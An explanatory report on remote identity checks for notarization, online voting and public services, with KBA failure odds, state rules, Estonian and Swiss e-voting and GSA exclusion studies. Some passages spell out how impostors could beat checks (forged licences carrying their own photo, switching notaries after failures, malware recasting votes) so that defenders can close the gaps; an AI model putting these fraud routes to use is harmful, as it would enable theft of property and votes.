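| Answers the impostor knows | Chance of passing on one try | Chance of passing within two tries |
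|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 36% | 59% |
| 4 or 5 | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that he knows the same number of answers on a new quiz. Real impostors can also rule out some choices, such as an address in a state where the victim has never lived. So the quiz works well against someone who knows nothing about Brandt but poorly against someone who knows three facts about her finances, and her son would know more than that. The National Notary Association points out that notary fraud often involves close relatives, and that a relative sitting off camera could supply the answers.

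The Texas waiting period is also easy to get around because it applies only to one notary, so an impostor who has failed twice could go to another the same day. An impostor who guessed at random and tried twice with each of ten notaries would have about a 13% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9933^20). A platform can prevent this by tracking failures across all its notaries, but the impostor could then move to another platform.

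The best-known real test of KBA was an attack on the US tax agency, the IRS. In 2015, the IRS announced that thieves had used stolen personal data to get into a service that gave people copies of their tax records. The service asked for details such as a Social Security number, then for answers to questions about the person's finances and history. More than 100,000 of about 200,000 attempts succeeded, and the IRS later raised the number of affected accounts to more than 700,000. The thieves were organised and had prepared, so their success rate doesn't apply to every impostor, but a fraudster trying to steal a house would probably prepare too.

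Honest people also fail the quiz. If Brandt has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in time, she will fail a five-question quiz about 8% of the time and fail it twice less than 1% of the time. If her chance on each question is 80%, those figures rise to 26% and 7%. I calculated these figures rather than taking them from measured results. Quiz companies rarely publish how many genuine signers fail, so a notary can't easily tell whether someone who fails is a fraud or has just forgotten an old address. The quiz also can't work for people who don't appear in American records, such as many foreign buyers.

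An ageing parent may therefore do worse on the quiz than a relative who is trying to rob her. Asking more questions wouldn't fix that, because the relative would know those answers too.

### What the states require

State laws differ over which checks a notary must use for a stranger, and over whether KBA has to be one of them.

| Rules | Ways to identify a stranger by video | Role of KBA |
|---|---|---|
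| Texas | Credential analysis plus identity proofing, both by a third party | Required |
| New York | Credential analysis plus identity proofing that meets IAL2 | Not named in the requirement, but common in practice |
| Virginia | Several listed methods, including credential analysis, earlier identity proofing, and a digital certificate unlocked by a biometric | One of the listed methods since July 2024 |
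| Uniform law | At least two different types of identity proofing | Not specified |
| MISMO standard | Credential analysis plus identity proofing | About five questions, 80% to pass, two minutes |

The uniform law is the Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model that states can adopt in full or in part. MISMO is a standards body for the US mortgage industry. Many remote notarizations involve home loans, so platforms that want this business have a strong reason to follow MISMO's figures, even in states with vaguer laws.

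OpenExamPrep's *Remote Identification Requirements* (2026), a study guide for prospective notaries, says that New York's rules require identity proofing at NIST's IAL2 and that platforms usually use KBA to meet this requirement. NIST's current guidelines don't accept KBA as a way to verify identity, so this practice doesn't meet IAL2. The guide's worked example makes the same mistake, saying that a signer has met IAL2 after she uploads her state ID, answers four of five KBA questions correctly and compares well with her photo.

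The session in that example also falls short of IAL2 because a state ID alone is not enough evidence. The notary's comparison of the signer with her ID could count, but only if the notary and the platform met NIST's requirements on training and on forged and injected video.

A platform could close most of the gap without a face scan. It could text a code to a phone account in the signer's name, which would count as fair evidence, and have a trained notary compare her face with the ID. It could also keep the quiz as a warning sign. This process would probably be no harder for most signers than the quiz, and easier for people with bad memories. A New York office that receives a remotely notarized document could ask the platform which of these steps it took.

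Virginia was among the first states to allow notarization by video, but it did not permit knowledge-based authentication (KBA) until 1 July 2024, according to Notary Geek's *Virginia KBA, online-notary identity methods, and apostille-risk investigation* (2026). Notary Geek argues that many earlier online notarizations of strangers had no clear legal basis, because platforms treated a selfie check as the "biometric" method in the law. It reads the term as meaning a biometric that unlocks an existing digital certificate, such as one on a government employee's smart card.

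Notary Geek is a notary business that competes for these customers, and its reading is a legal opinion, not a court ruling. Its argument from the law's wording is still plausible, because a selfie that matches a passport photo doesn't unlock anything. If a court agreed, people might have to defend old deeds and powers of attorney that nobody had forged. Adding KBA to the law fixed the problem only for sessions that use KBA.

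The SECURE Notarization Act, a federal bill, would allow notaries in every state to work by video under national minimum standards. The House of Representatives passed versions of it in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate voted on neither, and supporters introduced it again in 2025. The bill would help notarizations gain recognition across state lines, but it would do less to stop impostors if its standards required only the licence and quiz that most states already use.

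### Do the layers stop deepfakes?

The National Notary Association calls credential analysis and KBA "formidable obstacles" to deepfakes. An impostor who can synthesize Brandt's face and voice also needs a licence that passes credential analysis and detailed knowledge of her life. He has to inject the video into the call and respond naturally to the notary. In 2024, the association knew of no attempt to use a deepfake in an actual remote notarization.

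The argument is right that a deepfake alone isn't enough, because copying Brandt's face doesn't supply her mortgage balance. But thieves can buy that kind of information, as the IRS case shows, and credential analysis relies on the kind of document software that did worst in the Homeland Security tests. The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a successful deepfake would look like an ordinary notarization until the victim found out, which might take years if she rarely checks the title to her house.

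The bigger gap is that an impostor may not need a deepfake. He can put his own photograph on a forged licence in the name of someone who owns a vacant lot, then appear on the call as himself, and the notary will see that his face matches the licence. In Texas, the third party must check the licence details against official or other authoritative records, but those details would be correct because only the portrait is false. Comparing the portrait with the motor vehicle department's copy would catch him, but the Texas guidance doesn't mention this check.

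Earlier evidence gives a rough idea of how much each layer contributes. One document system in the Homeland Security tests accepted 13.8% of forgeries. The notary's comparison wouldn't stop any impostors with forged licences, so if half of them passed the quiz, as well-prepared impostors did in the IRS case, about 7% would get through (0.138 × 0.5). An impostor with Brandt's genuine licence would pass credential analysis but would need a deepfake to match her photo. If half passed the quiz and notaries missed 28% of the deepfakes, as ordinary viewers did, about 14% would succeed (0.5 × 0.28).

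Neither figure predicts how often fraud happens, because they combine results from different settings and stealing a licence is harder than forging one. They suggest the quiz provides much of the protection in both cases, which is worrying because NIST rejects that check. Mailing a code to the property owner's address instead would be slower but would stop most strangers.

Paper notarization has never been a strong barrier to fraud either. The National Notary Association acknowledges that impostors have appeared before notaries and signed away other people's houses. A notary in an office usually checks the licence by eye, without a database or special software. Forgers can also fake the notarization itself. In 2024, Lisa Findley, a Missouri woman, tried to force the sale of Graceland, Elvis Presley's former home, using loan papers that carried a Florida notary's stamp and signature. The notary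 said she had never met the supposed signer, Presley's daughter Lisa Marie. Findley pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 2025.

That trick is harder online, where the notary's digital certificate seals the document and a recording should exist. Remote notarization is therefore probably better at exposing fraud afterwards. Appearing in person is better at deterring it, because the impostor has to show his real face to a witness, within reach of the police. No published count compares fraud rates in the two systems, so the evidence doesn't support claims that either is safer overall.

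The National Notary Association's "fail-safe" for valuable documents, such as deeds, mortgages and powers of attorney, is for the signer and notary to meet in person, though they can still use an electronic document and a digital seal. Texas excludes wills from online notarization. For the power of attorney over Brandt's house, a visit to a notary's office seems worth the trouble if she can manage it, particularly because her son benefits from the document and is also the person best placed to pass her quiz. If she can't travel, the notary could call her on a number obtained independently, ask her son to leave the room, and check that she can explain in her own words what she is signing.

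## Authenticating voters in online elections

If someone says they were impersonated in a remote notarization, a court can watch the recording and cancel the document. An election office has to verify who is voting without learning how they voted, so it can't find and remove an impostor's ballot after counting it. An online election therefore has to stop impostors before the count.

### Separating the voter from the vote

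Estonia has let people vote online since 2005, and it is the only country that offers this to every voter in every election. Its system resembles a postal ballot in two envelopes, where a plain inner envelope hides the vote and a signed outer envelope shows who sent it. The State Electoral Office's *Introduction to i-voting* describes the procedure, which would go like this if Brandt's city copied it:

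1. Brandt opens the voting application on her computer and identifies herself with her electronic identity. The application checks that she may vote and shows her the right candidates.
2. She chooses a candidate, and the application encrypts her choice with the election's public key. This is the inner envelope. Opening it takes a different key, and only members of the electoral committee have access to that one.
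3. She signs the encrypted vote with her electronic identity, which adds the outer envelope. The application sends both to a collecting server.
4. An independent service time-stamps the vote, so auditors can later check that the collecting server has not dropped any.
5. After voting closes, officials cancel every vote that a voter has replaced, which leaves at most one per person.
6. Officials remove the signatures, and the voters' names go with them.
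7. Committee members use the opening key, and officials count the anonymous votes.

The collecting server records that Brandt voted but can't read her vote, while the computer that counts the votes can read hers without receiving her name.

The encryption has to mix in a new random number each time, which serves the same purpose as the salts in a mobile driver's licence. Otherwise someone running the server could encrypt each candidate's number and see which result matched Brandt's encrypted vote.

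Secrecy also depends on the committee that holds the opening key. If its members opened votes that still carried signatures, they would learn how everyone had voted. Estonia therefore splits access to the key among them and lets observers watch the count. To check the result, officials also shuffle the encrypted votes in a way that should not change the total, and auditors confirm that it hasn't.

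Guarding the decryption key so closely can also prevent officials from counting valid votes. In March 2026, officials in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes because of irregularities with PIN-protected USB sticks, according to Swissinfo. The votes were not counted, even though the voters had identified themselves properly.

Step 5 prevents double voting by keeping only the last online vote under each name. If Brandt also votes on paper, officials cancel her online vote and count the paper one.

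### Four ways to identify a voter

An election office usually starts with a list of eligible voters, so it needs to check that the person at the keyboard is the listed voter they claim to be, but not whether they live in the city. Four countries do this check quite differently.

| System | Credential | How the voter gets it | What an impersonator would need | Latest usage figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
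| Estonia, all voters | Chip card, Mobile-ID or the Smart-ID app, each with PINs | From the state, or by enrolling in the app | The card or phone, and its PINs | 270,818 online votes in October 2025, 46% of all votes |
| Switzerland, some cantons | Codes on a paper voting card | By post before each vote | The card, and any personal detail the site asks for | Fewer than 10,000 online votes in September 2024 |
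| France, voters abroad | Username and password | Username by email, password by text message | The voter's email and text messages | 459,539 online votes in the second round in 2024, 78% of votes from abroad |
| Philippines, voters abroad | One-time codes, after a document and face check | By email or text message | A document and face that pass enrolment, and the codes | 221,284 online votes in 2025, an 18% turnout |

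The Estonian figures come from the State Electoral Office's *Local elections 2025* (2025). Turnout in that election was 59%. The Swiss and French figures come from Barrat i Esteve's *Online Voting* (2025), a survey of 22 countries for the democracy institute International IDEA.

A deepfake of Brandt's face would be useless against Estonia's chip card, because the card has to sign the vote and doesn't check faces. The newer Smart-ID app, which Estonia first accepted for voting in the October 2025 local elections, needs neither a card reader nor a special SIM card. Priit Vinkel, a former head of the State Electoral Office, says in *What 2025 taught us about elections, technology, and trust* that 54% of "all voters" used it. He must mean 54% of online voters, or about 146,000 people, since only 46% of voters voted online.

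People can get Smart-ID at a customer service point, with an existing electronic identity, or through an automated face check. In the face check, the phone reads the chip in an identity document, and software compares the signed portrait with a selfie video and checks for liveness. SK ID Solutions, which runs the app, says in its *eID level of assurance mapping for Smart-ID* (2024) that its defences cover deepfakes and injected video, but this is the vendor's description, not a test result.

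According to Smart-ID's *Biometric identification*, the face check is open only to people who have or previously had an account, and the activation code goes to the phone or email they used before. A stranger would have to steal the identity document, fake the face and intercept the code. But a son who lives with his mother may already have access to her document and phone, so he would only have to fake her face. Minors are exempt from the account requirement, which matters a little because Estonians can vote in local elections at 16.

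Swiss voters receive a unique paper card before each vote, according to Digital Watch's *Switzerland resumes e-voting trials ahead of national votes in June*. The voter starts by typing a code from the card into the voting website. The card also has a different short code printed beside each possible answer. After the voter chooses, the site displays the code for the answer it has recorded, and she checks it against the card. Malware that changed her "no" to "yes" would not have the code for "no" to show her.

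When voters authenticate with a card sent by mail, a thief would have to steal a thousand cards to cast a thousand votes. The cards are less secure within a household, where a husband can open his wife's mail. They also take time to reach voters abroad, who are among those who gain most from voting online.

Swissinfo reports that the federal government limits Switzerland's online voting trials to 10% of the national electorate and 30% of a canton's, though voters abroad or with disabilities don't count towards the limits. The canton of Basel-Stadt has suspended its trials until the end of 2026. Thurgau planned to offer its residents "largely paperless" online voting from March 2026, according to the Swiss government, so the paper voting card may be phased out for some voters.

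In France, only citizens abroad can vote online. They receive a username by email and a password by text message, so breaking into a voter's email account isn't enough to vote. France Diplomatie's *Procédure de renouvellement de l'identifiant* (2025) shows that a voter can replace a lost username by giving their consular number, registered email address and texted password, but can't replace both the username and the password. This stops a thief who has neither, but many people read their email and texts on one phone, and a thief who can unlock it has both.

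Text messages have also been unreliable. France had to repeat part of its 2022 parliamentary election because of problems with online voting. *Retour d'expérience sur le vote par internet lors des élections consulaires* (Genetet, 2026), a letter from a member of parliament, reports that many voters in China and Iran could not vote online in the May 2026 consular elections because the text message never arrived. A parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale also describes problems with emailed usernames.

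The government planned to add another login for that election, using the certified digital identity France Identité. Hélène Conway's *Synthèse du propos de Pauline Carmona* (2026), a senator's summary of an official's remarks, reports that 12,000 volunteers tested it in March. This login would not depend on foreign phone networks. Certification includes an in-person identity check, so a deepfake would not help an impostor get a certified identity.

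In 2025, the Philippine election commission, Comelec, offered online voting to most registered voters abroad. *Online Overseas Voting* (Mendoza and Spinelli, 2025) describes how voters enrolled by filling in a form, entering a one-time code, photographing the data page of a passport, and letting the system take a live photo of their face. To vote, they then needed only their email address or phone number and another code. For enrolment, Comelec also accepted other documents, including driver's licences and seafarers' books, according to the Philippine Embassy in Berne's *Step by step guide on pre-voting enrollment for internet voting* (2025). Comelec's chairman said that expired documents were acceptable, according to *Comelec reminds overseas voters of pre-enrollment period for 2025 polls*.

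Only 234,475 of about 1.22 million eligible voters enrolled, but 94% of those who enrolled voted. Low public awareness and late enrolment links explain some of the low enrolment, and turnout among Filipinos abroad was just as low in the previous midterm elections, so the face check can't be the only reason.

Low enrolment also created an opening for impostors. A voter who tried to enrol would probably notice if somebody had already enrolled in her name, but nearly a million eligible voters never tried. An impostor with a photo of such a voter's passport and a good face swap might have voted in her place undetected, especially if Comelec let him give his own phone number. There is no known case of this. Accounts of the system don't describe how it tested for liveness.

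The Philippines could have avoided relying on face checks, because its voters abroad generally have to register in person at an embassy, a consulate or a Comelec office. A clerk could give each voter a sealed code during that visit. Comelec would still have to reach people who registered years ago, but it would need the face check only for them, if at all.

Of the four systems, the Philippine one depends directly on a camera, and Estonia's does for people who renew Smart-ID by selfie. The basic Swiss and French logins don't use one. Oman, which is not one of the four, relies on cameras more heavily than any of them. In its 2023 election, voters proved their identity through an app, using face recognition and a phone that could read their identity card. Barrat i Esteve notes that the app was the only way to vote and that 496,279 people used it. A voter whose face the software rejected could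 not go to a polling station instead.

### The Voatz app

In the best-known American experiment with online voting, West Virginia let some voters abroad cast ballots in 2018 with Voatz, a phone app. *Facial Recognition for Remote Electronic Voting*, by Heiberg, Krips and colleagues, describes how voters photographed an identity document, which the software compared with a live photo. Voters whose phones had a fingerprint reader also gave a fingerprint while voting. People who failed the face check had no other way to identify themselves in the app. The experiment's most serious problems were not with the face check.

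In February 2020, Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of MIT published a security analysis of Voatz. They took the Android app apart to see how it worked and ran it against a server they had built themselves. They found three ways to attack a vote without impersonating anyone:

- Somebody who controlled the voter's phone could switch off the app's defences, then read or change the vote.
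- Somebody who controlled the company's server could also change votes, despite the blockchain that Voatz advertised as a safeguard.
- Somebody who could only watch the network traffic might work out the vote from the size of the encrypted message, because the app sent more data for some candidates than for others.

The last attack shows that a system can encrypt ballots properly and still reveal votes. If a vote for one candidate always produced a message 60 bytes longer than a vote for the other, an internet provider could tell the votes apart without decrypting them. The usual remedy is to pad every message to the same length.

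Voatz objected that the researchers had used an old version of the app and had never connected to its real servers. That was a fair criticism of the method, but Trail of Bits, a security firm Voatz had hired, confirmed the vulnerabilities a month later. West Virginia stopped using the app.

Online voting in the United States now mostly means returning a marked ballot by email, fax or a web portal, which many states let military and overseas voters do, generally with a signed statement instead of a face check. In late 2025, the Mobile Voting Foundation, started by the investor Bradley Tusk, released VoteSecure, phone-voting software whose code anyone can inspect. Anchorage, Alaska, planned to offer phone voting in its city election in April 2026. Open code addresses one complaint about Voatz, which outsiders had to take apart to examine, but it doesn't protect voters whose phones are already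 infected with malware.

### Adding a face check to online voting

Heiberg and colleagues considered whether face recognition would improve online voting in general. They work for Cybernetica, an Estonian company that helps develop the country's voting system, and for the State Electoral Office, so they know the problem well but have some reason to prefer the Estonian approach.

Checking voters' faces by camera has three possible benefits in online elections. It could be an extra authentication factor where voters have no strong electronic identity and rely on codes sent by email or post. It could make it harder to use a voter's credentials without her knowledge, because malware can use an ID card left in a reader but can't easily produce a live face. The camera might also help against coercion by showing whether the voter is alone.

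The third idea, checking whether somebody was standing over Brandt, would require the system to film her and the room for as long as she was voting, as some universities do with students who take exams at home. The video might show her choice, for instance in a reflection or in the movements of her hands. Heiberg and colleagues think that democratic societies would not accept voting under surveillance. Filming probably wouldn't work either, because it would miss threats made before the call.

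The other two benefits last only if the check is compulsory. If Brandt can skip it, so can someone who has stolen her card. But a compulsory check excludes people without a good enough camera and wrongly rejects some of the rest. Heiberg and colleagues cite a false non-match rate of about 3% for the best matchers on photos taken in uncontrolled conditions. At that rate, a face check in Estonia's last election would have rejected about 8,100 of the 270,818 online voters, and staff would have had to handle about 60 cases an hour throughout the 131-hour voting period. Matchers have improved since, but even NIST's limit of 1% would have meant about 2,700 cases, not counting people rejected by the liveness check.

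Disputed photo checks are hard to settle because of the secret ballot. Officials have to resolve every dispute before they remove voters' names from the ballots, because nobody can withdraw a vote after that, even if an auditor decides after the count that a photo showed the wrong person. If the election office lets people vote and reviews their photos later, some will wrongly believe they have voted. If it makes them wait for the review, some will miss the deadline.

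Authenticating remote voters is much easier when their votes aren't secret, as in Canada's House of Commons. In 2021, the House began letting members vote through a phone app that compared their faces with official portraits. If two attempts failed, the party whip could confirm who the member was. Members' votes are public, so anyone who saw a vote under the wrong name could object.

Heiberg and colleagues saw privacy as the biggest obstacle to checking voters' faces. A company that checks faces would learn who took part in the election, and could in principle build a database of every voter's face. Whether someone voted can be sensitive, because abstaining may be a political statement. Comparing faces on the voter's own phone would avoid sending the images anywhere, but someone who controls the phone could fake the result.

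Heiberg and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks of face recognition outweigh its benefits where voters already have a secure electronic identity. Where they don't, it might help with registration or serve as an additional factor. Voters in the Philippines don't have such an identity, so the country's enrolment check is defensible on this view, though Heiberg and colleagues wrote before convincing live face swaps were cheap. They also prefer an identity that people use for many things, because people have good reason not to lend a card that also gives access to their bank account.

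### Malware, servers and coercion

Many security researchers oppose online voting however well it identifies voters. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended against returning marked ballots over the internet because no known technology could guarantee their secrecy, security and verifiability. Even if a voter proves her identity beyond doubt, malware on her computer can change her vote before it is encrypted, an intruder on the server can delete it, and her landlord can stand behind her while she chooses. Supporters of online voting answer the first two threats with verifiability, which lets voters and auditors check what happened, and the third with repeat voting, which lets voters replace an earlier vote.

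Estonian online voters can use an app on a separate phone to check whether malware on their computer has changed their vote. The computer gives the phone the random number it used to encrypt the vote, and the phone uses this number to work out which candidate the vote on the server is for. Malware would have to infect both devices to hide a change. RIA's *I-voting* reports that nearly 10% of online voters used the app in the 2024 European Parliament election, a record.

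Even if only 10% of voters check their recorded votes, they can expose a large attack. If malware changed 50 votes at random and each victim had a 10% chance of checking, the chance that nobody would notice is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But if it changed only ten votes, which could decide a close council race, that chance rises to 35%. Some victims who saw the wrong name might also assume they had clicked it by mistake.

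Estonians can't yet vote on their phones, partly because they would need another device to check their votes. According to the *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025) by ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, the main technical obstacles are how someone with only one phone would do this check and how to keep full control of an app that Apple and Google distribute.

In the Philippines, voters received a QR code after voting, but scanning it showed only encrypted data. Voters could confirm that the system held a ballot but not that it named the candidates they had chosen, so the code was a much weaker defence against malware.

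If a server is compromised in an Estonian election, the independent time-stamping service should reveal missing votes, and the audit of the shuffled votes should reveal a false count. These are good safeguards if someone competent and independent carries them out. ODIHR recommended that the law spell out the controls and require independent bodies to perform them. Some Estonian parties don't trust the current checks. EKRE, a right-wing opposition party, wants to suspend online voting in national elections until it is satisfied with them.

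To counter coercion, Estonia lets people vote online as often as they like during the voting period and counts only the last vote. Someone can vote as her landlord demands, then vote again after he leaves, and he can't tell whether she did. Before 2021, he could have waited until just before online voting closed, leaving her no time to vote again. Voters can now also cancel an online vote by going to a polling station on election day.

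In Estonia's 2021 local elections, 23,600 of the almost 274,000 people who voted online voted more than once, and almost 2,000 people cancelled an online vote with a paper ballot, according to ERR News' *Almost 2,000 people 'canceled' e-vote with paper ballot*. The figures don't show how many of these voters had been under pressure, since people also change their minds or try the system out.

Repeat voting doesn't protect a voter if the coercer keeps her credential. A carer who holds a resident's card and knows her PINs can vote for her late on Saturday, and the resident may be unable to get to a polling station. Members of the opposition party Isamaa told ODIHR that they worried about coercion in care homes, and Isamaa and the Centre Party have proposed face recognition to prevent it. That might stop a carer from voting when the resident is absent, but it wouldn't stop one who holds the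 phone up to the resident's face.

ODIHR suggested other measures, such as having voters declare that they are alone and voting freely, and auditing for several people voting in sequence on one device. The audits seem more useful, though they would also flag couples who share a laptop.

Malware can also exploit repeat voting. If Brandt leaves her card in the reader after voting and checking her vote, malware that has recorded her PINs could cast another vote, which would replace the one she checked. The city could send her a message after every vote so she would notice an extra one. But if her landlord could read her messages, he would learn that she had voted again after he left.

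Trade-offs are common in online voting. In *Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR (on how to give better recommendations for Internet voting)*, Willemson (2025) argues that some of ODIHR's past advice to Estonia would strengthen one part of the system by weakening another, and that ODIHR should say which it prefers. Willemson works for Cybernetica, but ODIHR's 2025 opinion accepts much of this argument. It acknowledges that no voting method can fully satisfy every electoral principle at once, and leaves it to the Estonian parliament to balance them.

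### The signature on a postal ballot

Postal voting is the realistic alternative for most people who can't get to a polling station, but its identity check is much weaker than a chip card. In a typical US state, a voter puts her ballot in an envelope and signs the outside. Election staff, sometimes using software, compare her signature with one on file, such as from her voter registration or driver's licence. If the two match, they separate the ballot from the envelope and count it. If not, many states let her confirm that the signature is hers. Other states ask for a witness or an identity number instead of comparing signatures.

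To cast someone else's mail ballot, a stranger would need the blank ballot and a passable copy of the voter's signature. A son who lives with the voter could get both at home. Signature checks also reject some honest voters, because signatures change with age and illness. In the 2020 general election, US officials rejected about 0.8% of returned mail ballots, about a third of them for a mismatched signature, or roughly 1 mail voter in 400. That is far fewer than a face check would turn away, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how many forgeries got through.

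Postal voting doesn't prevent coercion either. A landlord can watch Brandt fill in a paper ballot and post it for her, and she may have no way to replace it afterwards.

Postal voting fraud is hard to scale because a forger has to obtain, sign and return each envelope, and every one leaves paper that investigators can examine. In an online election, malware or a flaw in a voting server could change thousands of votes at once, perhaps from another country. Strong online authentication may therefore be better than a signature at keeping out one impostor, but a postal election is still safer overall.

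A city without an electronic identity like Estonia's can offer part of the convenience of online voting without its largest risk. It can send Brandt a blank ballot online, as US states already do for overseas voters who ask, and have her print it, mark it, sign the envelope and post it back. Only the return trip then depends on the mail being on time, and her marked ballot never passes through her computer or the city's server.

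## Keeping eligible people from being shut out

Every identity check turns away some eligible people along with the impostors. When few impostors try, nearly everyone it turns away is eligible. Before an office makes a check compulsory, it should estimate how many residents will fail it and give them another way to take part.

### Two calculations to do first

Suppose 1,000 genuine residents register for the rezoning hearing with a licence and a selfie. If the checks wrongly reject people at NIST's limits, 10% for documents and 1% for face matching, the document check rejects 100 people and the face matcher rejects 9 of the remaining 900. A liveness check with a 5% rejection rate, the limit in the Homeland Security tests, rejects about 45 of the remaining 891. About 846 people, or 84.6% (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95), pass on the first attempt.

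This assumes that the errors are independent. If they overlap as much as possible, because the same people have old phones and poor lighting, 90% pass. If nobody fails more than one check, 84% pass. Overlap makes little difference to how many people pass, but it leaves some people with several problems to fix instead of one.

Whether a person who fails once will fail again matters more. If each attempt were independent, 97.6% of people would pass within two attempts and 99.6% within three. But some problems, such as a scratched barcode, persist between attempts. If half of the 154 people who failed had a lasting problem, 77 would still be shut out however many times they tried.

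The office also needs to know how many of the people it rejects are impostors. In the Homeland Security tests, the liveness check PAD-A 5 rejected 4.8% of genuine people and accepted 3.3% of attacks. Suppose 100 impostors with fakes are among 100,000 participants. The check would reject 4,795 genuine people (99,900 × 0.048) and 97 impostors (100 × 0.967), so only about 2% of the people it rejected would be impostors. The share rises quickly with the number of attacks:

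| Impostors among 100,000 participants | Genuine people rejected | Impostors rejected | Impostors' share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,795 | 97 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4,752 | 967 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 4,560 | 4,835 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 4,320 | 9,670 | 69% |

A council hearing almost certainly belongs at the top of the table, while a benefits programme that fraud rings have targeted might belong near the bottom. A clerk at the hearing should treat a failed check as a reason to offer help. If the clerk's office announced that it had blocked 4,892 fraud attempts, 98% of those would not have been fraud.

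Allowing three attempts would shut out fewer genuine people, but how many fewer depends again on why they fail. If the attempts were independent, only about 11 genuine people would fail all three, but about 10 impostors would get in instead of 3. If half of the genuine people who fail did so for a lasting reason, about 2,400 genuine people would stay shut out, and impostors would still make up less than 4% of the people rejected.

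### Who fails a complete check

For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, the General Services Administration (GSA) recruited 3,991 residents between August 2023 and April 2024 to test complete identity checks. Each person photographed an identity card and took a selfie for five commercial products. The researchers reviewed the transactions by hand to remove fraudulent ones, so nearly all the rejections they counted were errors.

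They then compared rejection rates by age, gender, race and skin tone. For each product, they calculated a margin around the average rate. A group whose rate falls outside that margin probably differs for some reason other than chance.

| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Margin, in percentage points | Margin as a share of the average | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
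| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 43% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 55% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 34% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 35% | Black participants and people with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 15% | None |

Four of the five products rejected between 10% and 16% of genuine people, close to the 15.4% in the calculation above. The fifth, Hedgehog, rejected more than half. For most residents, the office's choice of product would affect their chance of being rejected more than their demographic group would.

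Differences between groups are still a concern. Dingo rejected more than 21% of Black participants, the top of its margin, compared with 16% of all participants. Three other products came close to the top of their margins for people with the darkest skin, but that group had only 576 members, so the study could not show whether the pattern was real. "None" in the table therefore means that the researchers found no gap big enough to rule out chance, which doesn't establish that the product treats everyone alike.

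The study probably understates how many people fail. It left out participants who quit partway, who may have been less comfortable with the technology. People without both an identity card and a suitable phone could not take part. The oldest age group was everyone over 50, so the results can't show how an 80-year-old would do. The researchers also did not publish how many frauds each product accepted, so Marmot may have rejected fewer people partly because it was more lenient.

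### NIST's 25% rule

NIST requires that a biometric system perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. In Temoshok and colleagues' example, a face matcher that rejects 0.6% of genuine people overall may reach at most 0.75% for any group. The rule also covers false matches, so a matcher with an overall false match rate of 1 in 10,000 may reach at most 1.25 in 10,000 for any group. Providers have to consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and they must use the same threshold for everybody.

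The 25% is relative, so in NIST's example it allows only 1.5 extra rejections per 1,000 people. But the rule covers only the biometric part of a check. Software that rejects one state's licences, or old cards that mostly older people carry, breaks no demographic limit. If NIST applied the rule to complete checks, Dingo would fail it, because its limit would be 25% above its average, or just under 20%.

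A gap this small is hard to detect. Suppose a study compares one group with an overall rejection rate that it already knows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about this many people in the group:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

Here *p* is the overall rate and *q* is the group's rate. For a complete check that rejects 10.5% of everyone and 13.1% of the group, *n* is about 1,100. For NIST's example of 0.6% and 0.75%, it is about 22,000. GSA's goal was 4,000 participants, with 800 from each of five racial and ethnic groups. That was enough to find large gaps but too few to test reliably for a 25% gap, even in the complete check. Comparing many groups at once requires more people.

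Developers can test a face matcher on millions of stored photos, so a provider can reasonably show that its matcher follows the rule, but those tests don't measure whether people of different ages can take a usable selfie. If a vendor says its product has "no bias", a city should ask how many people from each group took part in the test and how many of them the product rejected. At a 0.6% error rate, a test with 576 people would produce three or four errors, too few for a meaningful comparison.

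### People who cannot start

Error rates don't count people who lack the documents a check requires. According to 2024 estimates from a University of Maryland survey, about 21 million voting-age US citizens, just under 9%, had no current driver's licence. Another 12% had a licence without their current name or address, and about 1% had no government photo identification. If a service accepted only licences, about 910 of every 1,000 voting-age citizens could start the check, and about 770 would finish it at the first-attempt rate given above.

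Phones and internet access are unevenly spread. In Pew Research Center surveys, about nine in ten US adults own a smartphone, compared with roughly three-quarters of those 65 and over. About one in five adults has no broadband at home. In 2021, Pew found that 72% of disabled adults had a smartphone, compared with 88% of other adults.

Some people who own the required phone may still be unable to prove their identity with it. A blind resident may struggle to line up her licence in the camera, and a man with a stiff neck may not be able to turn his head as a liveness check requires. GSA's study did not compare results by disability, so it is unclear how often this happens.

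A person with a licence and a phone can also fail because companies hold few records about her. In October 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described how Login.gov sent each applicant's details to LexisNexis, a data company, which checked whether the details belonged to one person and whether that person owned the phone account. Someone on a parent's family plan would not match, and neither would many people with prepaid phones. Young adults and recent immigrants are the most likely to have few credit and account records.

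Login.gov's newsletter *New ID type* says that only people aged 18 and older may now create new identity-verified accounts. If a city required such an account for testimony, a 17-year-old could not testify about a plan to close her school. The White House memo *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) makes Login.gov the standard federal sign-in but lets agencies offer alternatives to people with limited official records, such as the young and those living abroad. Agencies must phase out alternatives that neither meet such a need nor spare many existing users a burden.

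### Failure rates in government services

Government services have reported much higher failure rates than most of the products in GSA's study. Britain's Verify, a shared sign-in service that came before GOV.UK One Login, was supposed to confirm the identity of 90% of the people who signed up, but The Register (2019) reported that the actual rate was 48%. Among people trying to reach the driver licensing agency, 38% set up an account, and 8.3% of those then gave details that didn't match the agency's records, so only about 35% (0.38 × 0.917) could have reached the service.

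The rate was also 38% for people claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit. According to BBC News' *Verify*, the department that pays it expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on checking people manually. Computer Weekly reports that the National Audit Office later found that only 20% of new claimants tried to verify their identity online.

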